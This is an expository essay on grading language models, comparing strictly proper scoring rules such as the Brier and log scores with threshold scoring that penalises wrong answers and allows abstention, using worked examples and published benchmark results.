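# Strictly proper scoring rules versus answer-or-abstain threshold scoring for language models

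## Grading an answer that may be wrong

A large language model usually answers a factual question whether or not its answer is right. Evaluators have two main ways to account for possible errors. One is to have the model state a probability that its answer is right and score that probability with a proper scoring rule. The other is to let the model decline to answer and to deduct points for wrong answers. A confidence threshold sets the size of the deduction. Both ideas are older than language models. Glenn Brier published his scoring rule for weather forecasts in 1950, and in 1970 C. K. Chow analyzed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

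Both methods need a signal of the model's confidence, which ordinary prose does not reliably provide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a "probably" or an "I think" gave some information about whether an answer was wrong, but far too little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

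### A question, an answer and a grader

Much of the debate concerns short factual questions with one right answer. A common source is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A second language model compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply of "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining, counts as not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

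Suppose a language model is asked what year a certain small museum opened. Its best answer is 1931, which has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct. This means that over many questions on which the model is equally well informed, its best answer would be right six times in ten. The value of p depends on the answer as well as the question, and would be lower if the model answered 1932 instead.

Nobody, including the model, observes p directly. The model can report an estimate of p, called its stated confidence, or q. A model with p = 0.6 might state 60%, but it might also state 95%.

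The expected score of a reply is the average score it would earn over many similar questions. We calculate it by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

The most common way to grade a model is by accuracy, the share of all questions that it gets right. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. For the museum question the two options compare as follows:

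- Answer 1931: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- "I don't know": 0

The expected score of answering is p, so answering beats the zero for abstaining at any p above 0, not just at 0.6. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess of September 10 has one chance in 365 of being right, which is a terrible basis for telling someone a date, but guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best reply under this kind of grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer.

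Kalai and colleagues also show how far accuracy can mislead, using two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA. The model o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on nearly all of the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first comparison because it abstained more often, and it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

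Accuracy is the dominant measure in language model evaluation. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an abstention may well score lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess affects the models as well as their rankings.

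### Asking for a number

In the stated-probability approach, the model answers as usual and is also asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess together with the model's confidence in it as a percentage. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked for the probability in a second message, after the model had answered. Either way, the reply to the museum question should amount to "1931, 60%".

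The Brier score, the most familiar scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the museum did open in 1931 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it did not. Stating 95% instead would improve the first score slightly, to 0.0025, but worsen the second much more, to 0.9025. For a given answer, the expected score is best when q = p. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench* to assess the confidence stated by 15 leading models, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated (calibration is discussed further below).

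"Confidence" has other meanings in this literature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish between the number a model writes out, the probabilities it assigns internally to each piece of text, and behavior such as hedging or refusing. The three can conflict for the same model on the same question. A user normally sees only the text, and q here always means the number in the text.

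### Asking for a choice

Under the threshold approach, the model either answers or abstains, without reporting a probability, and the grader deducts points for errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding an instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and lists the points for each outcome. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L = t/(1 − t) points, the error penalty. With this penalty, answering and abstaining have the same expected score when p, the probability that the answer is right, is exactly t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

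For the museum question, the better choice depends on the threshold:

- At t = 0.5, answering has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the model should answer.
- At t = 0.75, answering has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, and only the penalty for an error differs. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the prompt to state the penalty, so that the model can take it into account. A grader can also apply a penalty without announcing it. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, that deducts nothing for declining and gives a net score of 0 when a model has as many right answers as wrong ones. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 0.5.

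Papers use different scales for the same scoring rule. In Moon's prompts, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score of answering is p − t. When p = 0.6 and t = 0.75, the expected score of answering is lower than the score for abstaining by 0.15 on both of these scales and by 0.6 on the scale with the 3-point penalty.

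When a model may abstain, its error count alone is a poor measure of its performance, because a model that declines every question makes no errors. Researchers therefore also report coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. Declining every question gives a coverage of zero and a score of exactly 0 on the error-penalty scale. This score is a low but meaningful baseline, because a model that falls below it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

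### Calibration is not the same as telling right from wrong

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence should be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. In 1982, the statistician A. P. Dawid applied the same standard to weather forecasters. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

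Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always states 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. Calibration also differs from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly and states 0% has the largest error possible.

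The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The table shows each model's results if it answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

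| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when answering everything | 60% | 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Threshold score at t = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Coverage at t = 0.75 | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold score at t = 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 |

The third row is AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no discrimination. Model A's confidence can't be used to choose which questions to answer, so at t = 0.75 it must answer all 100 or none, and answering them all would score −0.6 per question. Model B can give only its 50 confident answers, earning 45 points and losing 15 for its five errors, for a total of 30 points over 100 questions.

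The Brier score and the threshold score can both separate these two models, at least in this example, while accuracy or calibration alone cannot. Both scores reward a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Real measurements also show a gap between calibration and discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of reading a model's confidence. Their calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, was more than twice as high for a signal based on consensus in the model's behavior as for the model's stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal.

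Published model reports rarely include enough information for even the simpler check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports and model cards for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They offer the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

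### Where the two approaches part

Scoring a model's stated confidence, such as "60%", and scoring its decision to answer or abstain can both discourage bluffing. The dispute is about whether the grader knows how much an error will harm whoever uses the answer, whether a model can raise its score by giving something other than its best answer, and what counts as correct when the answer runs to several paragraphs. It is also unclear whether a model's stated confidence matches its decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by asking models for both under penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. A score that works well for measuring a finished model may also work less well for training one.

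## The case for grading stated probabilities

The argument for scoring stated probabilities began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecasters who faced an arbitrary scoring system had to choose between ignoring it and adjusting their forecasts to suit it, by "hedging" or "playing the system". It was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier, a statistician at the U.S. Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they expected, and he found one for forecasts stated as probabilities. Accuracy grading puts a language model in a similar position, because the model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

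The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy described the general form of such scores in 1956, and by the 1970s they were used in meteorology, economics and psychology. They also became a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats a probability as someone's degree of belief. Leonard Savage, who did much to develop that theory, ended his 1971 paper on scoring rules with a long discussion of their practical use. Sono (2006) quotes that discussion at length, with a commentary in Japanese, in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*.

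### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence q and an outcome into a number. Suppose lower numbers are better, and let S(q; p) be a model's expected score when it states q and its answer has probability p of being correct. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≤ S(q; p) for every p and q, so no report does better on average than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign reversed, because they treat scores as rewards.

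A model can't observe p, so it has to use its own best estimate. If it estimates 70% when the true probability is 60%, a strictly proper score still gives it no reason to state anything but 70%. Its score will be worse on average than if it had estimated 60%, which gives it a reason to improve the estimate.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, unsquared, so lower scores are better. In the museum question from the previous section, p = 0.6. Stating 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 100% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery show that a similar linear score for continuous quantities is also improper and encourages forecasters to overstate whatever they think most likely.

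Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. One such rule deducts 1 point when the confidence is above 50% and the answer is wrong, or below 50% and the answer is right. An honest report always has the best possible expected score under this rule, but at p = 0.6 every other report above 50% has the same expected score, so a model could state 51% or 99% without doing worse on average.

### The Brier score

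The Brier score is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. Its expected value is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model's report doesn't affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For the museum question, an honest report of 60% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting 90% instead adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33.

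The formula also gives only a small penalty for reports near the true probability. A model that states 65% when the true probability is 60% loses an average of 0.05² = 0.0025 per question. This loss is hard to detect because the difference between the two reports' scores on any one question varies by chance about twenty times as much. A test would need roughly 1,500 such questions before the average loss was twice its standard error (the typical chance error in an average).

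This is a fair objection, but I would not give it much weight for evaluation. Few decisions depend on whether a probability is 60% or 65%, and the penalty grows with the square of the error, so if p = 0.6, claiming 90% is penalized 36 times as much as claiming 65%. The weakness matters more at the extremes. If p = 0.95 and the model claims to be certain, the penalty is again 0.0025, although someone relying on the answer might care a great deal about a one-in-twenty chance of error.

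### The log score

The log score is much harsher at the extremes. It is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm, so its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting the expected score of an honest report leaves the cost of misreporting:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To show that the log score is strictly proper, we need to show that D is positive unless q = p. The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying it to each logarithm in −D gives

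−D = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0.

So D is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. For the museum question, the average loss is 0.673 for an honest 60% and 0.984 for a claim of 90%.

The log score has no upper limit, so a model that states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, and its average stays infinite however many good answers it gives. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a comparison of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better (lower) Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But Trinity's log score was 0.587 and the Korean agency's was infinite, which can happen only if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten thought this severity unacceptable because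 it makes such a mistake "an unforgivable sin".

Savage had heard the same objection and proposed forbidding probabilities below about 0.001. If reports must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, the largest possible penalty is about 6.9, and reporting the true probability p still gives the best expected score for any p within those limits. This makes the log score usable, but it still penalizes a confident error far more than the Brier score does. An evaluator has to decide whether that is appropriate.

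### Why there are many proper scores

Both proofs follow from a general result by McCarthy and Savage, which Gneiting and Raftery state rigorously. The expected score of an honest report can be graphed against p. For the Brier score, the graph is the arch p(1 − p), which rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0.

A fixed report, such as q = 0.9, gets one score if the answer is right and another if it is wrong, so its expected score is a straight line in p. The line touches the arch at p = 0.9, where the report is honest, and lies above it everywhere else. At p = 0.6, the gap is 0.09, which is the expected added penalty for reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6.

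Any arch that curves downward throughout produces a strictly proper score in this way. If part of the arch is straight, several reports can tie for the best expected score, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. The penalty is weak near the truth because a tangent line separates slowly from a smooth curve close to the point where they touch. This is also true of the log score. At p = 0.6, stating 65% lowers the expected score by only about 0.005.

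There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and an evaluator's choice among them can change the ranking, as it did for the solar flare forecasts. Each proper score amounts to a weighted average of threshold scores, so the choice also determines how much each threshold counts. Savage pointed out that an ideal respondent would give the same answer under every strictly proper rule, but the choice matters for real respondents, who divide their effort among the parts of a question according to what the rule rewards.

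### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A single Brier score combines several aspects of performance. Following work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, researchers split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration and resolution are computed from answers grouped by stated confidence. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the model's overall accuracy. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

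The table applies this to four models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Models A and B are from the previous section. Model C separates its answers exactly as B does, with 45 right in the first group of 50 and 15 right in the second, but is overconfident in both groups. Model D states 95% for every answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
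| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 100% on 50, 60% on 50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| D | 95% on all 100 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Model C has a better Brier score than Model A despite its overconfidence, because its confidence helps identify the wrong answers. But its log score is infinite, because it gave five wrong answers a probability of 1.

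The split is useful for diagnosis. Model C's problem is easier to fix than Model D's, because relabeling Model C's 100% as 90% and its 60% as 30% would turn it into Model B. Model D gives every answer the same number, so relabeling its 95% as 60% would only turn it into Model A, and no relabeling can make its confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a version of the split that doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the forecasts, because the grouping can change the results.

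Brier's own example shows the value of resolution. In a set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those on the modern scale.)

A language model's stated probability is about its own answer, so the uncertainty term in its Brier score depends on its accuracy. Weather forecasters in the same city all have the same uncertainty term because they predict the same rain. A model that is right 10% of the time and always states 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than Model B's 0.15. The Brier score therefore measures how well a model judges its answers, and an evaluator who also wants to know how good the answers are must report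 accuracy as well.

### Why calibration error is not enough

Many evaluations report only the calibration part, usually as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, reports a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. Reporting both is better than reporting accuracy alone, but Models A and B would still tie on both figures.

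Calibration error is also a poor target, because a model can lower it by discarding information. Model C has an average gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. If it stated 60% for every answer, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.20 to 0.24.

Even an honest model can gain from this trick. Suppose Model B answers a fresh set of 100 questions, again with a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest. If it states those chances, the share of right answers in each group will differ a little from the stated confidence by luck, and the expected calibration error is about 0.04. If B stated 60% throughout, all 100 questions would form one group, some of the luck would cancel out, and the expected error would be about 0.03. Under a proper score, the honest report would do at least as well on average.

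A model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no calibration error. The Brier score doesn't fix this problem, since it also gives that model a perfect score of 0. This is possible because the model chooses the answer that it then rates.

### One report for many decisions

The strongest argument for asking for a probability is that people with different needs can all use the same reply. Suppose a model replies "1931, 60%" to the museum question. Someone playing a quiz game can go with 1931, but someone ordering a bronze plaque should check the date first. If the model had instead answered only when its confidence was above 0.5, the person ordering the plaque would have received 1931 without a warning. With a threshold of 0.95, the quiz player would have received no answer.

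The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know who will use the answer or decide how many points to deduct for an error. Savage described a similar problem for an official choosing a television weather forecaster for a city. The official wants the forecaster whose advice is worth most to the public, but the public includes anglers and barn painters, and there was little evidence about how people used forecasts or what the forecasts were worth to them. Stated probabilities let each person weigh the consequences of an error for themselves. This only works if the stated confidence is reasonably accurate across the whole range, since an inaccurate 60% would mislead both the quiz player and the plaque buyer.

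A stated probability also gives the evaluator more information per question. At a threshold of 0.5, a model that is 51% sure and a model that is 99% sure both answer, and the grader can't tell them apart. An abstention reveals even less, because the grader never sees the answer the model would have given. Savage gave a similar example, in which an oil company doesn't drill because its geologist advises against it, and nobody finds out whether the geologist was right. If a model always gives its best answer with a probability, the grader sees both on every question.

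Savage expected the same advantage in school exams. He suggested that students spread their confidence over the options in a multiple-choice question, and predicted that each question would take longer but distinguish better between students. He also thought ordinary tests taught two bad habits: treating a fairly sure opinion as certain, and treating a weak opinion as worthless. Accuracy grading encourages the first habit in language models. Requiring models to abstain below a high confidence threshold could encourage something like the second, because an answer held with 60% confidence is often useful.

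*Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams in university decision analysis programs where students assign a probability to every option and a strictly proper rule determines the grade. Their best strategy is to report their true beliefs instead of guessing.

### Forecasting benchmarks

Forecasting benchmarks are the closest match to Brier's original setting for language models. ForecastBench, for example, uses the Brier score to grade the probabilities that models give for future events. The benchmark specifies each event, so a model can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is easy to rate. The outcome is unknown when the model replies, so the model can't have memorized it. ConfidenceBench applies the same score to the harder case discussed above, in which models rate their own answers.

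Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when forecasters face the same set of situations, because some events are much easier to predict than others. A model that is added to a benchmark late, or that skips some questions, may score better just because its questions were easier.

Meteorologists often adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. However, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so this is mainly a problem for small tests.

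Rankings create another incentive that a proper score doesn't remove. Under such a score, honesty gives the best expected result, but a developer may care more about coming first. Savage noted that students competing for a single prize should maximize their chance of having the highest score, which isn't always the same as maximizing their expected score. A developer whose model is slightly behind might do better with exaggerated probabilities, which would usually lower the model's score but could occasionally put it first. Savage thought such distortions would probably be mild on a test with many questions.

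## The case for grading the choice to answer or abstain

A reader who gets the reply "1931, 60%" must still decide whether 60% is good enough to act on, and many readers won't think about it carefully. Threshold scoring has the model make that decision and grades it directly. As Kalai and colleagues argue, it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to attach a warning, especially for users who ignore warnings. Stated probabilities can also sound absurd in conversation, as when a chatbot offers a birthday along with a 1-in-365 chance that it is right.

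### Chow's reject rule

The method comes from pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs such as printed characters into categories. A machine that can't read a character reliably can reject it and leave it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for deciding when to reject.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its usual modern form. A right answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should reject whenever p is at most the threshold t = 1 − c. For example, if the penalty for having a clerk read a character is a fifth of the penalty for misreading it, the machine should accept only guesses that are more than 80% likely to be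 right. The penalty c can differ between inputs, so a digit on a check can have a higher threshold than a digit in a newsletter.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. For example, Model B from the previous sections is calibrated and gives 50 answers with a 90% chance of being right and 50 with a 30% chance. When the threshold rises past 0.3, the model withholds the 50 weaker answers, and we can expect 35 of them (70%) to be wrong. When it rises past 0.9, the model withholds the other 50, and we can expect 5 of those to be wrong. The total, 40, is the number of errors Model B makes when it answers everything. This calculation needs no answer key. If grading with one gives a very different number of errors, the model's confidence was wrong.

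*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. By the same logic, a language model that is overconfident about law but not about chemistry would do better with a stricter threshold for legal questions.

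### From a threshold to a penalty

Many human exams discourage guessing in a similar way, by deducting points for wrong answers or, equivalently, giving some credit for a blank. Kalai and colleagues list as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. The expected score of answering is

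p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L). The threshold is therefore t = L/(1 + L), and solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer equals the odds of being right at the threshold. At a 75% threshold, the odds are three to one, so three right answers make up for one error.

The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This gives a threshold of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who could rule out even one option gained by guessing among the rest, so the penalty discouraged only blind guessing. The penalties in the table below set much higher confidence thresholds.

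| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score of answering if p = 0.6 | Expected score of answering if p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39.0 | −4.0 |

The museum question, with p = 0.6, is worth answering only at the lowest of these thresholds. (The September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. Their 2026 paper has the correct figure of 3.)

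Very high thresholds are hard to use because they magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. At t = 0.99, an answer marked wrong loses 99 points. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will average 0, the same as a model that always abstains.

### Three scales for the same decision

It is easy to find the threshold on any scale. If a right answer earns R, abstaining earns A and a wrong answer earns W, answering is better when

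p > (A − W)/(R − W).

All three of the common scales have the same threshold, t:

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Expected gain from answering instead of abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −L | (p − t)/(1 − t) |
| 1 | t | 0 | p − t |
| 1 − t | 0 | −t | p − t |

On all three scales, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above t, and a lower one when it is below t. A model that maximizes its expected score therefore makes the same choices on each scale. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues used the scale that gives a reward of t for abstaining because they found it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A small test with the penalty wording gave similar results.

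The scales are no longer interchangeable when an evaluator averages results over several thresholds. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at t = 0.99 and gets 98 right. On the penalty scale it scores 98 − 198 = −100, or −1 per question, while abstaining throughout would score 0. On the scale that rewards abstention it averages 0.98, compared with 0.99 for abstaining throughout. An average on the penalty scale would depend mostly on the strictest threshold, so an evaluator should report each threshold separately or use one of the other scales.

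### Why the model should know the threshold

Most earlier work did not tell the model the error penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt or the system message (standing instructions that come before the user's question). To show the difference this makes, the table compares Model B's expected score per question under three fixed policies and under a policy that follows the stated threshold.

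| Policy | t = 0.2 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 0.50 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| Answer only the 50 confident questions | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the stated threshold | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

If the grader hides the threshold, Model B has to use one policy throughout, and each policy is best in only one column. Training the model to be cautious will lower its score on lenient tests, and training it to answer freely will lower its score on strict ones. When the prompt states the threshold, the model can choose the best policy every time. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a single model could be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold, but that no model can be best in general when thresholds are hidden, unless it is always right.

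Stating the threshold also avoids an argument about which one is correct. The ideal penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden penalty, and those whose models lose points could reasonably complain that nobody told them the rules. Even an arbitrary or random threshold is fair if the model is told what it is.

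Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking, so a general preference for caution can leave open how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Changing the benchmarks that people already use

Kalai and colleagues want to add stated thresholds to the tests that developers already compete on, rather than only create another benchmark for hallucinations (plausible but false statements). A separate test can work for a habit that models can drop without hurting their other scores, such as starting too many replies with "Certainly". But abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly every accuracy benchmark, so a few tests that reward it have little influence.

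Kalai and colleagues' survey of ten benchmarks supports this argument. They chose the benchmarks from four leaderboards they consulted in June 2025. Six measure multiple-choice accuracy or compare answers with a reference: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, BBH, MuSR and the hardest level of MATH. Humanity's Last Exam combines both formats. IFEval checks whether a model has followed instructions, and SWE-bench runs tests on the software patches a model writes. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for submitting a broken patch as for answering that it can't find a fix.

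The remaining benchmark, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale that may favor a flawed answer over "I don't know". A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which could include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. This is an inference from the scoring instructions, not a measurement of how WildBench's graders treat abstentions. The survey is also small, and some less prominent tests accept "I don't know", such as the bias test BBQ, where it is often the correct answer.

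Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, using figures from GPT-5's system card. The last two columns of the table below show those results rescored.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per question at L = 1 | Score per question at L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 | −0.56 |
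| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 | −2.01 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it scores lower than the newer model at any threshold above about 4%. Both models score below the always-abstain baseline of 0 at L = 1, so even the one that abstained more guessed too often for that penalty. But the prompt didn't say that errors would be penalized, and both models might have abstained more if it had.

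Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring method affects the case for reducing hallucinations, using SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

With no scoring rule in the prompt, this check reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the check. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. At a penalty of 1, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and Grok 4's from 0.22 to 0.26.

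The experiment demonstrates the incentive problem well, but it doesn't show that the benefit always comes from stating the penalty. At a penalty of 1, the check also helped when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Stating the rule mattered most when errors carried no penalty. The prompt then gave the models a reason to guess, and the check no longer reduced accuracy. But the researchers also changed the check for this condition. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining, so some of the gain probably came from the second attempt.

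### Auditing behavior across thresholds

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its probability of being correct is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below. The model never has to report a probability. An evaluator can test for behavioral calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers.

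A model can answer when it should abstain and still pass the obvious check, which is whether coverage falls as the threshold t rises and more than a share t of the answers are right at each threshold. If Model B answered everything at t = 0.5, 60% of its answers would be right, which is above the threshold. But half of those answers would have only a 30% chance of being right, and Model B would score 0.20 per question instead of the 0.40 it could get by withholding that half.

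A stricter check looks at the questions a model answers at one threshold but declines at the next. Suppose it answers 200 questions at t = 0.5 and declines 40 of them at t = 0.75. If it follows both thresholds, each of those 40 answers had a probability of being correct between 0.5 and 0.75, so we should expect 20 to 30 of them to be right. If only 10 are right, the model was overconfident at the lower threshold, and if 38 are right, it was too cautious at the higher one. This check uses Chow's connection between errors and rejections, but also requires an answer key.

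### Proper but not strictly proper

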